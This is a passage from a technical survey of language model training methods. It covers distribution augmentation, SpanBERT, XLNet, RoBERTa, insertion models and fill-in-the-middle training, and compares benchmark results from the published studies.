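The gain on enwik8 is about 2%. The figure without DistAug comes from earlier work and has no error bar, but the difference is too large to be explained by rounding alone. The translation result is much weaker evidence. Reversing sentences raised BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human reference translations, by 0.59, which is less than the uncertainty in the baseline. In both cases the DistAug model also used half as much dropout, as it did in many of the image experiments, so each comparison is between two tuned training recipes.

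A later study of text supports the view that the benefit depends on scarce data. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports experiments with a 150-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the amount recommended for its size. With ordinary training, its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes and then rose. Reversing half the samples, with a token to indicate the direction, lowered the minimum to 3.910 and delayed it until pass 32. Fill-in-the-middle training lowered the minimum to 3.947 but did not delay overfitting.

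The most effective single change in that study was replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones, which lowered the loss to 3.841. This needed no marker because the model still had to predict the original tokens, so it never learned to produce the noise. A marker is necessary when the transformation changes what the model has to predict, as reversal does. The study did not include a model trained on reversed text without the direction token, so it is unknown how much the token contributed.

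### Positions and an ignored condition

DistAug changes more than the data, though Bavarian and colleagues' description might suggest otherwise. For rotation, transposition, colour swapping and the jigsaw, Jun and colleagues also permuted the positional embeddings, so a pixel that a rotation moves from the top left corner to the top right keeps the embedding for the top left. The network therefore receives each value with its original position in the image, and only the order of the values changes.

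Permuting the position embeddings also gives the network a second source of information about the transformation, in addition to the start vector, because the positions of the first few numbers soon reveal it. Jun and colleagues found that permuting the embeddings made learning smoother and improved the result by about 0.01 bits per dimension, a small part of the total gain. In *train.py*, the program supplies positions as an input alongside the pixels, and permuting them is optional. The layers and the attention mask stay the same, but the network must accept positions as input instead of counting from the first token to the last.

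The same issue arises with text. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained partly on permuted text. The model receives the position of each input token and of the token to predict, because it could not otherwise infer the true order. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which compares diffusion models with models trained on reordered text, also shuffles the position numbers with the tokens. A plain reversal seems to require less information, since a single direction token was enough to produce the gain in the 150-million-parameter model.

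The other complication comes from Flow++, a different type of image model called an invertible flow, which turns random noise into a picture through a series of reversible steps. It has no start vector to replace, so Jun and colleagues made a modest change to the architecture, adding an embedding for the transformation to each of the small networks that control these steps. Training with rotation and transposition improved the loss from 3.08 to 2.98 bits per dimension, but many of the learned embeddings had nearly the same values, and pictures generated for different orientations looked alike. Jun and colleagues concluded that the network had not learned to use the condition, and expected that a model without it would have improved about as much.

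The calculation for a single bit suggests how this can happen. Rotation and transposition give eight orientations, so naming one supplies three bits, or about 0.001 bits per dimension. Using the condition can lower the loss by at most that amount, and most of a picture's orientation is already evident from the picture itself. A network can still learn to use a condition that helps so little, as the Sparse Transformer did with a similarly small signal. A lower loss after training with a condition is no evidence that the condition works, so developers have to test it by changing the marker and comparing the outputs.

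## SpanBERT and XLNet: changing the objective and the attention mechanism

Bavarian and colleagues named SpanBERT and XLNet, both from 2019, as their two examples of infilling through new architectures. Unlike CTRL and DistAug, these models were designed to turn text into informative vectors, and others could then fine-tune them to find answers in a passage or classify sentences. Both teams started from BERT, the masked language model, and tried to improve how it learns.

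### SpanBERT: hiding several words in a row

BERT hides tokens at random, which leaves many easy gaps. Joshi, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *SpanBERT*, give the example of a football team: "Denver" is easy to guess when the next word, "Broncos", is visible, but the full name is much harder. They therefore hid spans of consecutive words. The length ℓ of each span comes from a geometric distribution limited to ten words:

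P(ℓ) = 0.2 · 0.8^(ℓ−1) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰), for ℓ from 1 to 10

The spans that SpanBERT selects have a mean length of 3.8 words. One-word spans are the most common, at 22%, and ten-word spans make up 3%. SpanBERT adds spans at random places until it has selected 15% of the tokens, the same share as in BERT.

Joshi and colleagues also added a second prediction task, the span boundary objective. Systems that select a passage as an answer often represent it by the vectors of its first and last tokens, so it helps if vectors at a boundary contain information about the whole span. Let vⱼ be the network's output vector at position j. For a hidden span from position s to position e, the model computes a vector yᵢ for each hidden token xᵢ:

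yᵢ = f(vₛ₋₁, vₑ₊₁, pᵢ₋ₛ₊₁)

The first two inputs belong to the visible tokens just outside the span. The third is an embedding of the token's place within the span, and f is a small two-layer network. The loss for each hidden token is the sum of BERT's usual loss and the new one:

L(xᵢ) = − log p(xᵢ | vᵢ) − log p(xᵢ | yᵢ)

If "an American football game" occupies positions 5 to 8, the model predicts "football" once from v₇ and again from v₄, v₉ and p₃.

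The last change was to the training examples. BERT trains on pairs of text segments and predicts whether the second segment follows the first. Joshi and colleagues dropped this task and trained on single continuous segments of up to 512 tokens.

### Which change helped with what

Joshi and colleagues retrained BERT with better data preparation and more training steps, then compared SpanBERT with this stronger version. SQuAD is a question-answering test in which the model marks the answer in a passage. Coreference resolution means finding the expressions that refer to the same thing, and GLUE is a collection of nine sentence-level tests. The first four rows give F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

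| Test | Original BERT | Retrained BERT | Retrained on single segments | SpanBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 94.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 88.7 |
| Coreference | 77.1 | 78.3 | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Relations between entities | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| GLUE average | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 82.8 |

SpanBERT scores 5.4 points higher than the original BERT on SQuAD 2.0. Retraining alone accounts for 2.6 of those points, training on single segments for 0.7, and span masking and the boundary objective together for 2.1.

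A further set of experiments, with half as much training, added the changes one at a time:

| Training | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Coreference | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, two segments | 83.8 | 76.3 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| Spans, two segments | 85.4 | 78.8 | 76.4 | 83.4 |
| Spans, one segment | 86.7 | 80.0 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| Spans, one segment, boundary objective | 86.8 | 80.3 | 79.0 | 84.0 |

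Nearly all of the improvement in question answering came from how the program prepared the examples. The boundary objective mattered mainly for coreference, where it added 2.7 points after span masking had lowered the score. Joshi and colleagues also tried masking named entities or noun phrases, which they had to find with language-analysis software, but masking random spans worked as well or better on most tests.

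The benefit of spans may partly reflect BERT's low masking rate. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) varied the rate between 15% and 40%, and reports that masking random tokens worked as well as masking spans, or better, when each method used its own best rate. Masking more tokens at random also masks more neighbouring ones, so it removes many of the easy gaps without deliberately selecting spans.

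### XLNet: the case for a different objective

*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) raised more basic objections to existing training methods. In a left-to-right model, the vectors for "Thom Yorke" in the sentence "Thom Yorke is the singer of Radiohead" contain nothing about Radiohead, because the causal mask blocks later words. A system that scores each word's vector as a possible answer to "Who is the singer of Radiohead?" will therefore have trouble finding the name.

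BERT avoids this problem, but Yang and colleagues objected to its mask symbols, which are absent during fine-tuning, and to its independent predictions. Suppose both words of the name are hidden in "New York is a city". BERT's objective is

log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city)

If the only possible cities were New York and Los Angeles, and both were equally likely, BERT could do no better than give "New" and "Los" half the probability each in the first gap, and "York" and "Angeles" half each in the second. Multiplying these gives "New York" a probability of ¼, and the nonexistent "New Angeles" gets ¼ as well. A model that predicts "New" first and then uses it has the objective

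log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | New, is a city)

It can give "New York" the correct probability of ½ and "New Angeles" zero.

Yang and colleagues wanted context from both sides, a valid joint probability and no mask symbols. The chain rule allows this because it holds for any order of the tokens. A text of T tokens has T! possible orders, which is 24 for four tokens. XLNet draws an order z at random for each training text and maximises

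E [ log p(x_z₁) + log p(x_z₂ | x_z₁) + … + log p(x_z_T | x_z₁, …, x_z_T₋₁) ]

where E is the average over orders and z₁ is the position that comes first. Over many orders, each token serves as context for every other token, so the model learns to use both sides.

While DistAug rearranges the data and leaves the causal mask in place, XLNet keeps the text in its normal order and uses a different attention mask for each example to block the tokens that come later in z. Yang and colleagues considered this necessary because the model receives only normally ordered text during fine-tuning.

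### Why a standard Transformer fails

The tokens of the four-token text "Early birds catch worms" can be predicted in the order 3, 2, 4, 1 or the order 3, 2, 1, 4. Both orders begin with "catch" and then "birds", but the next token is "worms" at position 4 in the first order and "Early" at position 1 in the second.

A standard Transformer predicts the next token from a vector that summarises the tokens so far. This vector is the same whether the next token to predict is at position 1 or position 4, so the network has to give the same probabilities for both. Even with all other words ruled out, it could do no better than give each of the two correct words a probability of one half. Left-to-right models don't have this problem, because the next position is always one step to the right.

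The network therefore needs the target position as an input, but this creates two requirements that a single vector cannot meet. When the model predicts "worms", the vector at position 4 must not contain that word, or the task would be trivial. When the model then predicts "Early", the vector at position 4 must contain "worms", because the word is now part of the context.

XLNet keeps two vectors for a position. The content vector h includes the token and its context, as in a standard Transformer, while the query vector g includes the position and the context but not the token. In the first layer, h is the token's embedding, and g is a trainable vector that is the same for all positions. Each layer then updates both:

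new g(zₜ) = Attention(query from g(zₜ); keys and values from h(z₁), …, h(zₜ₋₁))

new h(zₜ) = Attention(query from h(zₜ); keys and values from h(z₁), …, h(zₜ))

The two streams, h and g, can use the same information, except that h also has access to its own token. The attention scores account for position by using how far apart two tokens are in the original text. The streams share weights, and the model makes its prediction from g in the last layer.

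For the order 3, 2, 4, 1, the two streams have access to these tokens:

| Step | Position and token to predict | Query stream | Content stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, "catch" | None | catch |
| 2 | 2, "birds" | catch | catch, birds |
| 3 | 4, "worms" | catch, birds | catch, birds, worms |
| 4 | 1, "Early" | catch, birds, worms | catch, birds, worms, Early |

At step 3, neither stream can use "Early", although it is the first word of the text. At step 4, the model predicts "Early" from all the words that follow it. After pretraining, developers can discard the query stream and fine-tune the content stream as they would any other Transformer.

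### How much the new order contributed

In early experiments, training on complete permutations converged slowly. The first tokens in an order are hard to predict because they have little or no context. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict only the last tokens in each order, about one in K. With K = 4, the model in the example would predict only "Early". They used K = 6 for the large model, so it predicts about 17% of the tokens, close to BERT's 15%. Predicting fewer tokens also saves computation, since the others don't need query vectors. The predicted tokens form spans of one to five tokens, much as in SpanBERT.

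XLNet also has two features of an earlier network, Transformer-XL, that aren't specific to permuted orders. Its attention uses the relative distances between tokens, and a memory stores vectors from the previous segment of a long text. To separate the effects, Yang and colleagues trained small models on the same books and Wikipedia articles. RACE is a reading test from English exams in China.

| Model | RACE accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 F1 | MNLI accuracy |
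|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 |
| Transformer-XL with BERT's objective | 65.0 | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| XLNet, K = 7 | 66.1 | 81.3 | 85.8 |
| XLNet, K = 6 | 66.7 | 81.0 | 85.6 |

On SQuAD 2.0, the Transformer-XL model with BERT's objective already achieved about two thirds of the gain over BERT. On RACE and MNLI, the new objective contributed more than half of the gain. Removing the memory from the K = 6 model reduced its RACE score by 1.1 points.

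The objective's advantage was less clear in another controlled comparison. *BART* (2019) tests XLNet's objective without the parts from Transformer-XL. The resulting model scored lower than one trained with masked language modelling on SQuAD 1.1 (89.1 against 90.0) and slightly higher on MNLI (83.7 against 83.5). Much of the benefit of permuted prediction may therefore depend on the rest of XLNet's design.

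Removing mask symbols also seems to matter little. *ELECTRA* (2020) tested this by having a second model fill BERT's gaps with plausible words, while BERT still had to restore the originals. This version did only slightly better than ordinary BERT, which already reduces the mismatch with mask-free text by leaving some selected tokens unmasked.

### RoBERTa: the same objective with better training

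In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) tested how much BERT could improve without a new objective or architecture. They kept masked language modelling but removed the task of predicting whether two segments belong together. They also chose new masks each time a text appeared in training, and trained with larger batches on more data.

The table below shows results for large models. The number of training sequences is the batch size multiplied by the number of steps.

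| Model | Text | Training sequences | SQuAD 2.0 F1 | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| XLNet | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| XLNet, more data | 126 GB | 1 billion | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa, more data | 160 GB | 4 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| XLNet with RoBERTa's settings | 158 GB | 4 billion | 90.6 | 90.8 |

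Trained on similar text, RoBERTa came close to XLNet on SQuAD 2.0 and overtook it on MNLI, but it processed about three times as many sequences. The comparison therefore shows that BERT was undertrained, not that the two objectives are equally good. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that other methods might also improve with more tuning.

Yang and colleagues added the last row in a revised version of their paper, using RoBERTa's training settings. XLNet's scores improved, and it led RoBERTa by 1.2 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.6 on MNLI, although RoBERTa remained slightly ahead on two smaller GLUE tests. Better training had raised a masked language model's SQuAD 2.0 score by 7.6 points, more than six times XLNet's remaining lead. That lead may also come partly from Transformer-XL, which Yang and colleagues thought could explain why XLNet's gains were usually larger on tasks with longer texts.

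Smaller models gave a similar result with equal amounts of training. Liu and colleagues raised BERT's SQuAD 2.0 score from 76.3 to 79.7, closing about two thirds of the gap to XLNet's 81.3.

### Are they new architectures?

SpanBERT changes the training objective and the preparation of the data, but keeps the configuration and attention mechanism of the large BERT model. Joshi and colleagues changed the masking, the segments and the loss. The boundary objective needs a small extra network during pretraining, but the models they fine-tuned for question answering consist of the usual encoder and a simple classifier.

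XLNet does change the network, since the two streams, the variable masks and the memory are all part of its attention mechanism. Even so, whether a difference counts as one of objective or architecture depends on how the model is described. In *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning*, Kong, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) showed that XLNet's training can be treated as masked language modelling with random attention masks. On this account, BERT and XLNet maximise the same kind of objective and differ mainly in the encoder. Zihang Dai worked on both this paper and XLNet.

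Earlier in the same discussion of related work, Bavarian and colleagues described SpanBERT and XLNet more exactly. They called SpanBERT a masked language model for learning representations, and noted that such models usually train on gaps much shorter than a sentence or a line of code. They described XLNet as a change to the attention mask that allows any order of generation.

Neither SpanBERT nor XLNet was designed to fill gaps of unknown length, which fill-in-the-middle training later taught models to do. SpanBERT masks spans of at most ten words, and the number of mask symbols reveals how many tokens are missing. XLNet has a valid joint probability, so it can in principle generate text, but each query vector belongs to a definite position. Shen, Quach and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Blank Language Models* that XLNet therefore cannot fill a gap of unknown length. They also thought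 that predicting a small share of the tokens from all the rest, as XLNet does, was better suited to learning representations than to generation.

The comparison in *BART* supports this view. When writing long answers to questions, the left-to-right model had a perplexity of 21.4, compared with 24.0 for the permuted model and 24.8 for the masked one. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. On SQuAD 1.1, however, the left-to-right model scored only 76.7, while the other two scored about 90. Choosing an objective involved a trade-off between understanding a given text and generating a new one.

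XLNet shows that an architectural solution can involve extra work. It needed a second stream of vectors to make its objective workable, and it predicts only a minority of the tokens so that training converges faster. SpanBERT shows that changes to the training task can be simple to implement and still bring large gains.

### Models that insert words

Other researchers did design networks for flexible generation. In *Insertion Transformer*, Stern, Chan and colleagues (2019) removed the causal mask from the part of a Transformer that generates text, and trained it to choose both a word and where to insert it. To write "three friends ate lunch together", the model can start with "ate", then add "friends" and "together" on either side, and then insert "three" and "lunch". Because it can insert a word into every gap at once, a text of n tokens needs only about log₂ n steps.

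On English-to-German translation, this model scored 27.41 BLEU, compared with 27.3 for the original Transformer. However, it learned from a standard Transformer's translations instead of human ones, which raised its scores by three to four points in preliminary tests. An insertion also changes the context of every other token, so the network has to recompute all its vectors after each step. *Reviser* (2026) estimates that generating 128 tokens takes about twice the computation of left-to-right generation if the model inserts tokens in parallel, and 65 times as much if it inserts them one by one.

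The Insertion Transformer has no built-in way for a user to specify where words may go. The Blank Language Model of Shen and colleagues marks each gap with a special blank symbol. The model replaces a blank with a word and can leave a new blank on the left, the right, both sides or neither. The text that fills a gap can therefore be any length, and the text outside it cannot change.

Shen and colleagues compared this design with two models that learned infilling from formatted data. One rewrote the whole document with the gaps filled, and the other produced only the missing pieces, separated by a marker. Depending on how much text was missing, the first model produced invalid output in 15% to 41% of cases, for example by losing existing words. The second failed in 28% to 47%, often because it produced the wrong number of pieces. The Blank Language Model's output was always valid because its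 design rules out these errors. Its BLEU score was only slightly higher than the first model's, at 86.5 against 86.3 when 10% of the words were missing and 34.8 against 34.0 when half were.

This is direct evidence that a built-in structure can be more reliable than a learned format, at least for small models trained on 100,000 documents, many with several gaps. But the structure made ordinary language modelling worse. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the Blank Language Model had an estimated perplexity of 42.5, compared with 30.1 for a left-to-right Transformer from earlier work.

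Later work has narrowed that gap. *Insertion Language Models* (2025) describes a model that inserts one token at a time and performs about as well as left-to-right models when generating text without a prompt. It can also fill gaps of unknown length, which masked diffusion models cannot easily do. *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Insertion Language Models* (2026) derives a training objective for such models from the mathematics of diffusion.

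## Fill-in-the-middle: teaching infilling by rearranging documents

Programmers often add code in the middle of a file, for example to complete a function or insert an import. The code after the cursor helps show what belongs there, but a left-to-right model can use only the code before it. Fill-in-the-middle (FIM) training removes this limitation by rearranging documents instead of changing the network.

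Donahue, Lee and Liang had already used the basic idea in *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks* (2020). They replaced parts of a text with blank tokens, appended the missing parts at the end, separated by answer tokens, and trained an unmodified GPT-2 on the resulting examples. The format adds only 2k + 1 tokens to a text with k gaps. CM3, a model for web documents with text and images, and InCoder, a model for program code, used similar formats in 2022.

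Bavarian and colleagues limited the task to one gap. This rules out an error that Shen and colleagues had found with several gaps, where a model often produced the wrong number of missing pieces. Bavarian and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model loses any of its ordinary ability when it learns to infill.

### Moving the middle to the end

A program prepares the training data as follows:

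1. It selects a document with a fixed probability, called the FIM rate, and leaves the other documents in their normal order.
2. It cuts the selected document at two random character positions into a prefix, a middle and a suffix.
3. It converts each part into tokens separately and adds sentinel tokens to mark the parts.
4. It puts the middle last and adds an end token.

The model then trains on the rearranged document with ordinary next-token prediction. The loss covers all three parts, not just the middle, so the model learns from about as many predictions as it would with an unaltered document. Preliminary experiments suggested that including all three parts was crucial for preserving ordinary left-to-right ability.

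Cutting the Python line `def f(r): area = 3.14*r*r; return area` after the first `ar` and the first `*r` gives the prefix `def f(r): ar`, the middle `ea = 3.14*r` and the suffix `*r; return area`. The words in capitals below stand for special tokens.

| Format | Training sequence |
|---|---|
| Prefix, suffix, middle | `PREFIX def f(r): ar SUFFIX *r; return area MIDDLE ea = 3.14*r END` |
| Suffix, prefix, middle | `PREFIX SUFFIX *r; return area MIDDLE def f(r): area = 3.14*r END` |

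To fill a gap in a user's document, a program builds the same sequence up to the point where the missing text should begin. This prompt ends with the middle sentinel in the prefix-first format and with `ar` in the suffix-first format, where the model continues the word. Generation stops when the model produces the end token, which indicates that the new text connects to the suffix, so the length of the gap doesn't have to be known in advance.

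The suffix-first format leaves the space after the prefix sentinel empty and puts the prefix after the middle sentinel. Bavarian and colleagues chose this arrangement so that the two formats would overlap. When a random cut leaves the prefix empty, the prefix-first format produces the same pattern, so training on one format also gives the model practice with the other.

Putting the suffix first also saves computation while a user types. A program normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. If the prefix comes first, each new character before the cursor changes the context of the whole suffix, so the program must recompute the suffix's keys and values. They remain valid when the suffix comes first, because the new characters come after it.

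The models processed 2,048 tokens at a time, so long documents had to be divided. Rearranging a document before dividing it could put the suffix and the middle in different pieces. Bavarian and colleagues got consistently better infilling when they divided the text first and then rearranged the documents within each piece. The share of correctly filled gaps rose clearly, although the loss on rearranged text improved by only about 0.001 per token.

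### Why the causal mask can stay

In the prefix-first format, the chain rule gives the probability of a document as

p(prefix) · p(suffix | prefix) · p(middle | prefix, suffix)

The suffix now comes before the middle, so the causal mask no longer hides it. When the model predicts `ea`, it can use the word `area` in the return statement, which came later in the original document. However, the model can no longer use the middle to predict the suffix.

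XLNet needed a second stream of vectors because the same earlier tokens could lead to different target positions. FIM avoids this problem because a sentinel marks which part comes next, and within each part the next token is always the one to the right. Unlike DistAug for images, FIM also does not permute the position information along with the data. The FIM models used relative distances between tokens, but preliminary results suggested that absolute positions would also work.

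Infilling remains harder than continuing a text because the new passage has to fit both sides and stop at the right moment. In the experiments, access to the suffix lowered the loss on the middle, but the loss on a whole rearranged document was higher than on the same document in its normal order. If the model doesn't produce the end token in the right place, it may write its own ending and ignore the suffix. It may also copy the suffix into the gap and then repeat itself indefinitely.

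### Testing ordinary ability

Bavarian and colleagues trained 32 models on 100 billion tokens each. They used eight model sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each size on code and on natural language, with FIM rates of 0% and 50%.

Although the FIM models were trained with only about half of their documents in the normal order, their loss on normal text matched that of the other models. They also did equally well, within the margin of error, on tests of reading comprehension and common sense, and on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems in which unit tests check the generated program. Bavarian and colleagues called this the "FIM-for-free property".

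Their explanation is that a rearranged document amounts to three shorter documents. The model still predicts tokens from left to right within each part, so it learns mostly the same things about ordinary text.

To find how high the FIM rate could go, they trained models with 844 million parameters on 50 billion tokens at six rates from 0% to 100%. Rates of up to 90% had no noticeable effect on the loss for normal text. At 100%, when no document remained in its normal order, that loss rose, although HumanEval scores stayed about the same.

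Higher rates improved infilling. At a rate of 90%, the 6.9-billion-parameter code model correctly filled 55.1% of random gaps and 44.1% of multi-line gaps, compared with 52.1% and 40.6% at a rate of 50%. Bavarian and colleagues had chosen 50% for the main series because the infilling loss hardly changed with the rate. As with DistAug, the average loss was a poor measure of whether the model had learned the conditional behaviour, and the difference appeared only in its output.

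### A skill tied to its training format

Infilling ability transfers poorly to formats the model was not trained on. The next table shows the share of gaps that 844-million-parameter models filled correctly, by training format and test format. A single-line gap is one missing line of a program, while a random gap can begin and end anywhere.

| Training format | FIM rate | Single line, prefix-first test | Single line, suffix-first test | Random gap, prefix-first test | Random gap, suffix-first test |
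|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 0.550 | 0.595 | 0.367 | 0.379 |
| Both | 90% | 0.616 | 0.622 | 0.397 | 0.420 |
| Prefix first | 90% | 0.583 | 0.625 | 0.362 | 0.274 |
| Suffix first | 90% | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.007 | 0.386 |

The model trained only on the suffix-first format solved 58.6% of the single-line tasks in that format and 2.3% in the prefix-first format, although the text around the gap was the same. In its training data, the suffix sentinel always came immediately after the prefix sentinel, and the text after the middle sentinel always began with the prefix. Given a prefix-first prompt, the model probably tended to restart the document instead of filling the gap.

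The model trained only on the prefix-first format did much better in the suffix-first format, because empty prefixes had given it some practice. Training on both formats was most efficient. With a FIM rate of 50%, the mixed model did about as well on suffix-first tests as the specialised model with a rate of 90%.

The places where the program cuts documents matter just as much. Bavarian and colleagues trained models with 411 million parameters to fill gaps that consisted of whole lines, whole tokens or arbitrary stretches of characters:

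| Cuts in training | Single-line gaps | Multi-line gaps | Random gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between lines | 0.586 | 0.269 | 0.015 |
| Between tokens | 0.548 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Between any characters | 0.557 | 0.250 | 0.321 |

The model trained to fill in whole lines did slightly better on that task but failed almost completely on other kinds of gap. Cutting the training documents at token boundaries also worked badly for random gaps, because a gap can begin inside a word that the tokenizer normally keeps in one piece. This happens, for example, when a user pauses after typing `ar`. Only the model trained with character-level cuts had learned that the missing text might begin with `ea`.

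A bug in the training of a later model illustrates why the FIM rate matters. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the bug made the rate lower than intended for most of the training of a model with 15 billion parameters. That model reproduced 54.7% of missing JavaScript lines exactly, while the version with 3 billion parameters reproduced 73.0%. In Python, the scores were 48.4% and 59.1%.

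### The cost of adding infilling later

Learning infilling during pretraining seemed to have no downside, so one might expect a finished model to learn it quickly. Bavarian and colleagues tested this with a 1.4-billion-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens without FIM. They fine-tuned it in 16 ways, using every combination of four learning rates, which determine the size of each parameter update, two FIM rates (50% and 90%) and two training lengths (25 and 50 billion tokens).

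They then compared the results with a model of the same size that had used a 50% FIM rate from the start. Only one of the 16 fine-tuned models caught up. It used the higher FIM rate, the full pretraining learning rate and 50 billion tokens of fine-tuning, so matching the baseline took 50% more training. HumanEval scores also dropped sharply at the start of fine-tuning, especially at high learning rates, and recovered only by the end.

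Bavarian and colleagues suggested that the difficulty lies in attention across the whole document. The model has already learned to predict the next token within each part, but the relations between the parts are new. In the prefix-first format, for example, the entire suffix separates the text just before the gap from the start of the middle. Ordinary pretraining may have fixed attention patterns so firmly that they change only slowly and with large updates. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it directly.

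Matching a model trained with FIM from the start takes extensive fine-tuning. A small amount was enough for some infilling ability, which may suffice for less demanding uses. Even so, the experiment weakens the argument that new data is the easier way to add a skill, because the data has to enter training early to avoid that extensive fine-tuning.

### Later tests of the claim that infilling is free

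Several teams have since compared models with and without FIM, and most found a small loss. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) found a small loss in models with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 118 billion tokens of Python, Java and JavaScript. With a FIM rate of 50%, the share of HumanEval problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts fell from 39% to 36% in Python, from 37% to 35% in Java and from 37% to 33% in JavaScript. On MBPP, a collection of simple programming tasks, each score fell by one point.

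In *CodeGen2*, Nijkamp, Hayashi and colleagues (2023) expected to confirm the original finding with a model of about a billion parameters, but they measured a loss of about one point on HumanEval. They left open whether a more careful reproduction would remove the loss.

*Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (Gong, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger drop in billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens with a FIM rate of 70%. The study compared random cuts with cuts that follow the structure of the code. In the second method, a program builds an abstract syntax tree, which represents how the code's expressions, statements and functions fit inside each other, and then removes one or more complete branches, such as a whole condition or a group of statements.

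| Test | No FIM | Random cuts | Cuts along the syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, problems solved | 15.9% | 11.6% | 15.9% |
| MBPP+, problems solved | 34.5% | 31.5% | 35.3% |
| Filling in algorithm blocks | 26.5% | 28.2% | 33.5% |
| Filling in control-flow expressions | 31.0% | 36.1% | 41.2% |
| Perplexity on code added in real edits | 1.390 | 1.283 | 1.269 |

The first two rows measure ordinary left-to-right programming. The model got worse at it when trained with random cuts, but not when the cuts followed the syntax. Gong and colleagues suspected that random cuts break up coherent code and create noisy boundaries. The differences are only 7 of 164 problems on HumanEval+ and 11 of 371 on MBPP+, so a single pair of training runs cannot establish their exact size.

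The syntax method has an advantage on the infilling tests in the middle of the table partly because the tests remove the same kinds of code units as the method does. On code that developers had added to real projects, its advantage over random cuts was much smaller than the advantage of either method over training without FIM. Gong and colleagues kept random cuts in 10% of the FIM examples because the model would otherwise have failed at gaps that don't follow the syntax.

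Models with 8 billion parameters showed the same difference between the two methods after training on a trillion tokens. On HumanEval+, the model with random cuts scored 32.3% and the model with syntactic cuts scored 37.8%. No model was trained the same way without FIM, so this comparison can't show whether random cuts still harm ordinary ability at that size.

In natural language, the most recent comparison supports the original claim. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens, most of them from web pages. For one model, they put half of the web documents and all of a smaller set of book excerpts in FIM format. The two models scored almost identically on eight general tests. FIM can even help when data is scarce, as it did in the 75-million-token experiments described earlier.

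These studies suggest that FIM at moderate rates causes little or no loss in performance. The losses appeared mainly in code and in models with about a billion parameters. Bavarian and colleagues compared more model sizes than any of the later teams, which makes a large general loss unlikely, but they acknowledged that they could not exclude losses on benchmarks they hadn't tried.

Models with similar scores can differ in how well they recall their training data. The book excerpts in von Arx and Dieudonné's experiment occurred between 1 and 128 times in the training data. Given 100 tokens from an excerpt, the left-to-right model gave a probability of at least 0.1% to the exact next 32 tokens in 3,279 cases, compared with 2,230 for the FIM model. This is probably because the left-to-right model received the same sequence each time, while FIM cut each copy at different points. The FIM model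 was slightly better at recalling passages approximately, and at 128 repetitions it also produced more exact matches.

The experiment also found that the FIM model used the text on both sides of a gap but relied more on the text before it. The missing text had a perplexity of 27.9 when the 100 available tokens all came before the gap, and 60.2 when they all came after it. Replacing the suffix with unrelated text hurt recall, but replacing the prefix hurt it much more. These tests used memorised books, so the results may not apply equally to new text.

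### Comparisons with other objectives and networks

The results are good evidence for one part of the 2022 argument, that FIM works with a standard Transformer and needs a few new tokens and a short program to rearrange text. They don't show that FIM is better than SpanBERT or XLNet, because there was no matched comparison.

Nijkamp and colleagues came closer to a direct test by changing the attention mask. Their prefix language model removes the causal mask from the first part of a sequence, so tokens there can use context on both sides, and keeps it for the part the model generates. They compared this model with a standard decoder, training both on the same mixture of next-token prediction and restoring hidden spans.

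| Test | Standard causal mask | Two-sided attention in the first part |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.99% | 6.71% |
| Filling in single lines | 43.37% | 39.11% |
| Filling in several lines | 17.40% | 17.25% |
| Answering yes-or-no questions after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 80.6% |

The altered mask helped the model understand a given text but did not help with infilling. Because the mask makes later tokens visible in the first part of the text, the model cannot learn next-token prediction there and has fewer predictions to learn from. Nijkamp and colleagues suspected that this explained the model's weaker programming results. FIM avoids this problem by keeping the loss on every part of the document.

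A different alternative did better than FIM. Nguyen, Karampatziakis and Chen (2023), in *Meet in the Middle*, trained one network to predict text in both directions, with a special token to indicate which direction it should use. Let p→ be the probabilities of the forward model, which uses the text before a token, and p← those of the backward model, which uses the text after it. The loss for token xᵢ is

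− log p→(xᵢ) − log p←(xᵢ) + 0.1 · D

D = ½ Σ_z | p→(z) − p←(z) |

The sum covers all tokens z in the vocabulary, so D measures how much the two predictions differ. If the forward model gives "fox" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, while the backward model gives each 0.5, then D is ½ · (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. This term rewards agreement on the probability of every token, while the usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct one. After training, the forward model can work alone as an ordinary language model.

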